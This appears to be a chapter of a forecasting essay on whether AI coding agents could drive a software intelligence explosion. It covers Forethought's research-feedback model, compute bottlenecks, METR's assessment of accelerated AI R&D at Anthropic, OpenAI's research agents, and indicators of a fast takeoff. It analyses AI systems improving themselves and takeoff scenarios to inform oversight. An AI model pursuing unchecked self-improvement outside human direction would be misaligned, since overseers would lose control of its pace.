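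This comparison slightly understates the case for premise 4 because it includes only the very best models. Height is a poor guide to who scores the most points in a professional basketball league, since nearly all the players are tall, but it matters a lot in the general population. Similarly, a comparison of all models since 2023 would show that those better at software are usually better at law and biology too.

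But that correlation could exist even if software skill contributes nothing to the other abilities. A newer model typically has more computing power and better training data for everything, which could improve all its abilities at once. If a company trained its next model far more heavily on software, the model's software skill could improve without the usual improvement in its other abilities.

An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only how much code a model learns from. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) trained small models with and without code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 percent, knowledge of the world by up to 4.2 percent, and performance on code twelvefold. The twelvefold figure looks especially large because models that have hardly seen any code start from almost nothing. Some skill therefore transfers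 from code to other tasks, but the gains there are far smaller than the gain at code.

Those models were tiny by present standards, and the experiment tested the effect of code that models read in training, not of the practice on tests that produces today's coding agents. Practice could transfer better, since an agent that learns to find faults in programs may also get better at finding faults in arguments. The unformalised proofs from October are weak evidence for this, but the experiment on blank answers is weak evidence against it, because any good programmer checks for missing data.

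### How much other work can become software

Premise 4 can also be defended on the grounds that much other work can be turned into software, even if skill at software doesn't transfer. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for something that would impress his readers, and from that single prompt it made a short film with a twist ending, entirely out of code. Asked to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to build a newsletter for people who sell equipment to those governments. Models can also operate programs written for people. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task.

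Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 is almost there, and calls it "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in some areas. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, so meeting it requires much less than superintelligence does.

The model did less well on the Auden course. Its first version was "accurate and joyless", and after Mollick complained, the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but didn't find any of them itself. Mollick was impressed by the business plan but stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business. Turning a task into software lets an agent do it quickly, but doesn't necessarily give the agent a way to test whether the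 result is good.

The most ambitious version of this defence is that an AI doesn't need to be good at a task if it can write a program that is. A programmer who plays chess badly can write a program that beats the world champion. Similarly, an agent that knew little about proteins might build a specialised system that predicted their shapes. If so, a good enough programmer would be able to do almost anything by writing programs to do it.

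This works well for chess because the programmer can let two versions of the program play ten thousand games overnight and keep the winner. It would work for proteins if laboratories had already measured enough protein shapes to test the predictions against. It would be much harder to write a program that ran a hospital well, because finding out which of two versions was better might take a year, and the worse one's mistakes would harm patients.

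## From faster software to faster AI progress

An agent that cannot write a good program for running a hospital may still be able to write a better AI. Much of the work of building a model is programming, and companies can test a new one without waiting a year. If faster programming leads to better AI, and better AI speeds up programming further, the compression argument could be wrong about today's agents and superintelligence could still be only a few years away.

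### From code to a better model

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that models would learn more from their training text if the easy passages came first. She writes code to sort the text, trains one small model on sorted text and another on shuffled text, and compares them. If sorting helps, she tries it on a larger model, since a method that helps small models may do nothing for large ones. If it helps there too, the company uses the method in its next big training run, which can take months. The resulting model is better at writing code, including the code for her next experiment.

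Suppose a researcher's project takes two days of coding, ten of training runs and three of thinking. An agent that does the coding instantly cuts the project from 15 days to 13, because the training and thinking take as long as before. Her research goes only 15 percent faster. She gains more if she uses the spare days to start other experiments, but these need chips, which her company also needs to train its next model, serve its customers and run the agents. Research can therefore stall for lack of computing power even when agents write code instantly.

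The researcher also has to choose a question that is worth ten days of computing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, but one test suggests that its judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed various models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another model, which could see how each session had ended, compared the proposals with the researcher's own choice. It rated the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. For Mythos Preview, five months later, the figure was 64 percent. The improvement means more than either score, because it is fairly easy to do better than people at moments when they are known to have gone wrong.

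Somebody also has to check the code that AI writes. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, leaving the rest for people or tests to find. Anthropic expects human review to limit the pace of AI development if people can't read code as fast as agents write it.

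### When each improvement speeds up the next

Economists have a standard model of research that can show whether such a loop would keep accelerating or slow down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies such a model to AI systems that can do all the work of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress caused by AI improving AI software, with the stock of chips held fixed.

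In the model, *A* is the level of AI software. If *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much, for example by running twice as many copies of an equally good AI. *R* is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The model says that

growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^λ · *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas. If β is 1, doubling the level of the software halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

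While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software provides more researchers on the same chips, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β).

Progress therefore accelerates if the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. If β = 1 and *r* is 1.2, each doubling of the software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If *r* is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take.

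| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months | Ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years | 5.8 months |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5 years | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 15 years | 2.5 years |

The length of the first doubling matters as much as *r*. Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all of AI R&D, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, so the first doubling could take much less time than doublings do today. If it took one month, software would improve sixteenfold in under six months even at *r* = 0.7, whereas if it took six months, the same improvement would take about 20 months even at *r* = 1.2. Progress can therefore be very fast for a while even if it can't keep accelerating.

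(A thousandfold improvement in *A* is not a thousandfold improvement in intelligence. It means that the same chips do a thousand times as much, and nobody knows how much cleverer a model a company could build with that.)

### Estimates of *r*

The past offers a way to estimate *r*. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort also grew steadily, the model implies that

*r* = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort.

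Suppose software doubles in efficiency every six months. If that requires research effort to double every year, *r* is 2. If it requires research effort to double every four months, *r* is about 0.67.

Forethought collected several measurements of how quickly software becomes more efficient. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing power needed to recognise images at a given standard fell to an eighteenth, so efficiency doubled every 15 months. Efficiency at translation doubled every four to six months. For training language models, the best estimate is a doubling every eight months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settles on a doubling time of about six months for language models. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers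 has grown, so *r* is probably above 1.

These data support a conclusion little stronger than "probably." The 95 percent interval for the eight-month figure runs from five to 14 months. If research effort had doubled every eight months (an invented figure), *r* could range from 0.57 to 1.6, which includes both an explosion and a slowdown.

A second problem is that the calculation attributes all of the progress in those years to the researchers, although companies also gave them far more chips for experiments. If the extra chips caused much of the progress, then *r* is lower when the number of chips stops growing.

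### The dispute over computing power

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Anthropic, for example, regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But a company's engineers have presumably spent years speeding up the programs that train its largest models, so an AI would find much less to improve there.

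The reply is also weaker if useful experiments have to be large. To learn whether a method improves its best model, a company may need to test it on a model nearly as large, and its best model keeps growing. The company would then spend the savings from cheaper training on bigger experiments rather than more of them.

In economic terms, the dispute is about how easily thinking can replace experiments. If a million AI researchers can work out in advance which nine ideas out of ten will fail, they need only a tenth of the chips, but if they have to test every idea, most of them will spend their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Two of the four companies did not exist for most of that period, and AI did hardly any of the research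 at any of them. The data can show how people used extra chips, but they are weak evidence of what a million AI researchers would do without extra chips.

Training time is another obstacle. If each new generation of AI needs three months of training, the loop can repeat at most four times a year. Companies could use more efficient software to shorten the run, but they would then give up some of the improvement in the model. They can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Forethought cites an analysis in which single changes of this kind, such as better prompting or fine-tuning, often improved performance in a particular area as much as using five times the computing power for training would.

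Whitfill has since worked with eight other economists on a more detailed model, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a METR (2026) note on the paper, Whitfill and his co-author Tom Cunningham point out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any case of AI helping to improve AI, while others use it only for a loop that needs no people or that makes growth faster than exponential. They avoid the phrase as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

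Whitfill and Cunningham are least sure how much better models would speed up the discovery of better methods. Forethought's simple model assumes an answer by having research effort grow in step with *A*. Whitfill and Cunningham list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, experiments, and chips for training or running models. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numbers a very loose first draft.

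### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's programs as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added in May, up from a few percent before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures lines of code.

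Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would mean for research. He starts by assuming that before AI, researchers spent half their time coding and the other half on everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. The simplest formula economists use for two inputs of equal importance is

research output = √(code × other work).

If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The result depends a good deal on the share of their time researchers had spent coding. The same method gives a factor of 1.9 if that share was 30 percent and 4.3 if it was 70 percent.

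The formula also assumes that code can replace other research work to a moderate degree. The true degree might be much lower, because code is useless to somebody with no idea what to test, or much higher, because researchers can try everything instead of working out what to try. Kwa repeated the calculation for a range of cases and found that the result hardly changed.

| How well code replaces other research work | Implied speedup in coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
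|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers whose coding gets faster will spend less time on it. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made them enormously faster at it, and that frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they will code nearly all day, and a much smaller speedup explains the same eightfold rise. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when code rises by a factor of about 7.4. (Kwa calls this a fun mathematical coincidence.)

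Code quality makes more difference. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In a METR experiment from early 2025, changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when developers could use AI. Also adjusting for length, using a middle value from that range, lowers the estimate to about two times. Some of the new code may also have little value. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years for the same work. But Anthropic had put this work off, and in practice nobody would have spent four years on it. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5 times, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

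More output per researcher still isn't the same as faster AI progress, because progress also depends on chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

With the same chips, 2.83 times as much labour makes AI progress 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77, times as fast. An eightfold rise in code therefore less than doubles the pace of AI progress. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year. The same formula suggests that this multiplies the pace by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, so each year's new chips speed up progress nearly as much as coding agents had in total by mid-2026.

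Staff give higher estimates when asked directly. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median answer was that they got about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. On one straightforward reading, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI helps Anthropic as much as it would help to have all its technical employees work four times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that would more than double the pace of progress, but Anthropic said in April that AI's effect was well short of a doubling. The most likely explanation is that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

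Developers have overestimated how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, they thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In a later METR survey (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, perhaps because they remembered the experiment.

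### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these figures measure the inputs to research. From August to October 2026, METR tried to measure the output, which was how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work.

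METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

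Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration. If so, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it progress would be 1.18 times as fast as before. AI would then have multiplied the pace by

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

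Kwa's calculation from lines of code gave 1.77, or about 1.66 with his central guess of 2.5 for research output. The agreement is encouraging because one estimate starts from how much code people add and the other from how well models do on tests, but it may be partly luck, since each depends on a guessed number.

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also reports finding no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration in the coming year. This may be its most important finding, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

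The redactions make small differences in wording important. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Nobody could measure the speedup precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but a reader of the public version might well have imagined a figure like 1.3.

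Some well-informed people expected roughly that. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. The public could easily miss the change, because part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz says that, based on the released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

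The tests are another weakness. Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of them, which makes further progress hard to see. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tests are also mainly tasks with clear answers, which are the tasks AI does best.

Even if the figure of 1.9 were reliable, we could infer little about *r* from it, because when AI takes over part of the research, effort rises and progress speeds up whatever the value of *r*. Progress at a company with *r* at 0.7 could double and then slow down again as ideas became harder to find. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". People still do some of the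 research, and *r* matters most once AI does all of it.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the ideas and decide what to scale up.

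OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. OpenAI therefore could not rely on agents for some of its own programming, even though it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem with 10,000 of them.

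A 46 percent success rate is more useful when a test can show which attempts worked, because a researcher can then run two independent attempts and have a 71 percent chance of at least one success. Without such a test, she has to read both attempts and may lose much of the time she hoped to save.

OpenAI also measures how much AI its researchers use. In September, the company was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this counts how long the agents ran, whether or not they found anything. The heaviest tenth of users at OpenAI increased their spending on agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, and by November some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day. That suggests they find the agents valuable,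 though it also means the agents are using chips that could otherwise run experiments.

### Patel's case and Naam's

Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would soon match or beat the best experts in every field, perhaps as early as 2027.

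His main reason is that AI research suits the abilities AI already has. A company doesn't need to understand why a method works as long as it makes models better, and the field has needed little new theory in the past fifteen years. It mostly needs somebody who knows every nearby field and will patiently try one combination of ideas after another. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to him that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many already saw the promise of attention, its central mechanism. On this view, an AI that had read everything might have combined the ideas sooner.

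That looks easier in hindsight than it was. Suppose that in 2015 there were 1,000 plausible ways to combine the known ideas, and a laboratory had enough chips to test 50 a month. Testing them all would have taken 20 months, nearly as long as the two years Patel hopes to save. An AI with good judgement could have tested the most promising combinations first, but Anthropic says Claude is weakest at judging what to test. The final check in AI research may also be a training run on thousands of chips, which takes far more computation than an agent needs to check a mathematical proof.

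In Anthropic's best demonstration of automated research, agents studied how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Owen's agents did much worse on a task closer to what companies need, recovering only 15 percent of the improvement from a known training technique.

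Patel could answer that agents don't have to be brilliant. Anthropic similarly argues that big new ideas come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can still direct far more work than before. Agents also show some signs of taking on more than routine jobs. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "led" more than 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. A trend that steep could reach full automation in 2027, although the last few percent may well be the hardest to automate.

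In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, and he expects progress to stay extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he doubts that it will accelerate out of control. From the best current data, he estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that each further step takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI merely to keep up their present pace.

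Naam also wrote in late September, less than six weeks before METR's assessment, that there were no signs of acceleration. That now looks wrong, at least for Anthropic. His estimate of the loop's strength is less affected, because the pace of progress can double even if the loop can't sustain itself. He admits that the data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Forethought's estimate that *r* is probably above 1 is no more secure than his, because both apply a simple model to rough data from a time when people did most of the research.

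The model's results depend heavily on the choice between them. Naam's estimate corresponds to an *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, and with β = 1 each doubling would take about 1.8 times as long as the last. If full automation made the first doubling take one month, the next three would take about 1.8, 3.3 and 5.9 months. Software would then improve sixteenfold in the first year, which takes two years at today's rate of one doubling every six months. The fifth doubling would take more than ten months, so with no new chips progress would by then be slower than it is now. With *r* at 1.2 and the same first doubling, ten doublings would take less than six months.

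## Observations that would point to a fast takeoff

An *r* of 0.2 and an *r* of 1.2 would both allow a burst of very fast progress once AI took over its own research, so the burst alone would not show which value was correct. It would help to measure things that would differ between a fast takeoff and steady progress. Steady progress here means that AI keeps improving at about its recent rate, which by some measures is already several doublings a year.

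### A definition that people could check

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Many people would now also call a six-month takeoff fast, since governments could do little in that time. The length of a takeoff is hard to measure because it starts when AI is about as capable as humans, and people disagree about when that is. Altman said in June 2025 that the takeoff had started, but many people still think it hasn't.

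In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids this problem by looking at the economy. Under his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has had.

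Suppose growth is 10, 18, 25 and 35 percent in four successive years and 100 percent in the fifth. The first four years multiply output by

1.10 × 1.18 × 1.25 × 1.35 ≈ 2.19,

so the takeoff is slow. If growth in those four years is only 3, 4, 6 and 10 percent, output rises by a factor of 1.25 before it doubles in the fifth, and the takeoff is fast.

Both sides could agree on the result of this test, but they would not know it until world output had doubled in a year. The test also measures economic growth rather than AI progress. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in two months, but factories and regulators took fifteen years to catch up, output might well double over four years before it doubled in one, and the takeoff would count as slow.

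### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measurement of AI progress is METR's time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert needs to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times skilled contractors on most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and security. It then runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the model's success to the human times, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

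A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes much sooner. The model succeeds about half the time across tasks of that length, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

In a fast takeoff, each doubling of the longest time horizon should take less time than the last. If progress is steady, the doubling time should stay near the most recent figure of about four months. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but doublings have since become quicker. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135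 days for 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update found some abilities still growing exponentially.

The difference between steady and accelerating doubling is hard to see at first. If the horizon's first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. Yet after one year the horizon would be 10.4 times as long as at the start, compared with 8 times under steady doubling. After two years it would be about 415 times as long, compared with 64 times.

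The gap between 8 and 10.4 is much smaller than the measurement error. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, which is more than a year's progress at one doubling every four months. METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was then using. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. The November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks, which should help.

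The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, 2026) allowed for errors in the times humans took to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although a systematic error could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3.

A change in the doubling time can still be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so part of the acceleration around that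 time may be due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than faster improvement in the models.

Forecasters can also mistake their own surprise for acceleration. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this far too low, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. But going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes one doubling every 3.3 months, only slightly faster than the recent trend. Her first forecast was too low mainly because she had given a lot of weight to the older, slower trend.

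Some people expect the trend to bend upwards. Todd gives the usual reason in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a post from spring 2026: an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a project of several weeks should also manage one of several months. A commenter objected that a junior programmer who can build a major feature alone still can't lead a million-line project.

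The tasks are also much tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents could handle and 41 times as long as those Google's could. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. If the gap stayed the same, real work would be 20 months behind the tests, and takeoff could be just as fast. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, but they are a good reason not to rely on the tests alone.

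### The slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines dozens of benchmarks, so it depends less on one set of tasks than the time horizon does. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. If the record keeps rising at 14 points a year, it should be about 188 in November 2027. If the rate has doubled, it should be about 202. In a fast takeoff, the rate would keep increasing.

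Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this in April. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores up to a given date and checked how well each predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which goes to infinity on a definite date. For the index, METR's time horizon and a collection of mathematics tests, two separate straight lines predicted best. One was for older models, and the other, two to three times as steep, was for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

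On this evidence, a new way of training models raised the pace once, around 2024, and the pace then held steady. A feedback loop would keep raising the pace. But several accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't rule them out. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no change of pace. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions.

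A single model well above the trend line is weak evidence of a fast takeoff. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two months. Todd considered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large training run, a general skill at long tasks that would keep producing gains, and AI that was speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible, because AI wasn't yet helping researchers enough to explain the jump. He advised checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. METR later estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

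A rising index can also overstate how useful the models are, since the two highest-scoring models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees when Hong tested them.

### Rates of discovery

If AI were speeding up research in general, people should be discovering things faster. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in public records from security, mathematics and computing, taking January 2026 as the point when a change might appear.

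Security changed most. The maintainers of cURL, a tool for transferring data, disclosed nine vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026, a rate about eight times as high. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, disclosed six in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. These increases partly reflect how much money people now spend looking for vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities reported rose by 45 percent, but the number that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10 percent.

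METR saw some acceleration in mathematics but found it hard to measure. The big proofs of the autumn came later and have made the case for acceleration much stronger. Counting papers would be a poor substitute for counting solved problems. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that researchers were posting more papers, but that the papers did not seem to contain more theorems, tables or figures.

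Records for making programs more efficient bear most directly on takeoff, since that is how AI would improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. METR followed seven of these records and found no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and no gain is credited to AI. METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", given how well AI does at such problems in published demonstrations.

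AI companies may keep their best methods secret, and Anthropic has also limited how much its public Fable 5 model can help people build frontier AI. Public records could therefore stay flat while progress inside the companies sped up sharply. A sudden steepening in those records would be strong evidence of acceleration, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it.

### Savings in computation that AI finds

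A company can see directly when AI reduces the computation needed for a given ability. In a fast takeoff, AI would find large reductions, and each would help to find the next. If progress is steady, AI will contribute useful reductions, and the computation needed will keep halving about every six to eight months, as it has in recent years.

Most of the savings that companies have disclosed are small. METR's note quotes Google DeepMind's announcement from May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one important calculation by 23 percent, which cut the training time of the Gemini model by 1 percent. Since

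0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5,

it would take 69 such savings to halve the training time. OpenAI later reported a gain of over 15 percent in how efficiently its models generate text, after GPT-5.6 had run part of the work. Five gains of that size would double efficiency, so a company that found one every month would be well ahead of the usual pace.

The clearest public contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, where people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019. By August AI had made five of the contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total. Progress had been regular since September 2025 after a slow spell, and some contestants may have used AI without mentioning it.

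METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that tested how much a better model helps. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 as help. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart. If every four months brought another 1.8-fold gain, researchers would be nearly six times as fast at such tasks after a year. However, this was one small pilot, and its task had a clear score to improve, which suits AI.

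### Research projects without human direction

Full automation of AI research would require AI to complete long projects alone, including choosing what to try next. In a fast takeoff, the length of the longest projects AI can complete alone would grow from days to months within about a year. If progress is steady, people will keep giving directions for years, though less and less often.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June and thought the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. In September, METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the older Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain.

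METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. An AI designing a test the staff wanted to use would therefore be a more informative sign of a fast takeoff than another long program.

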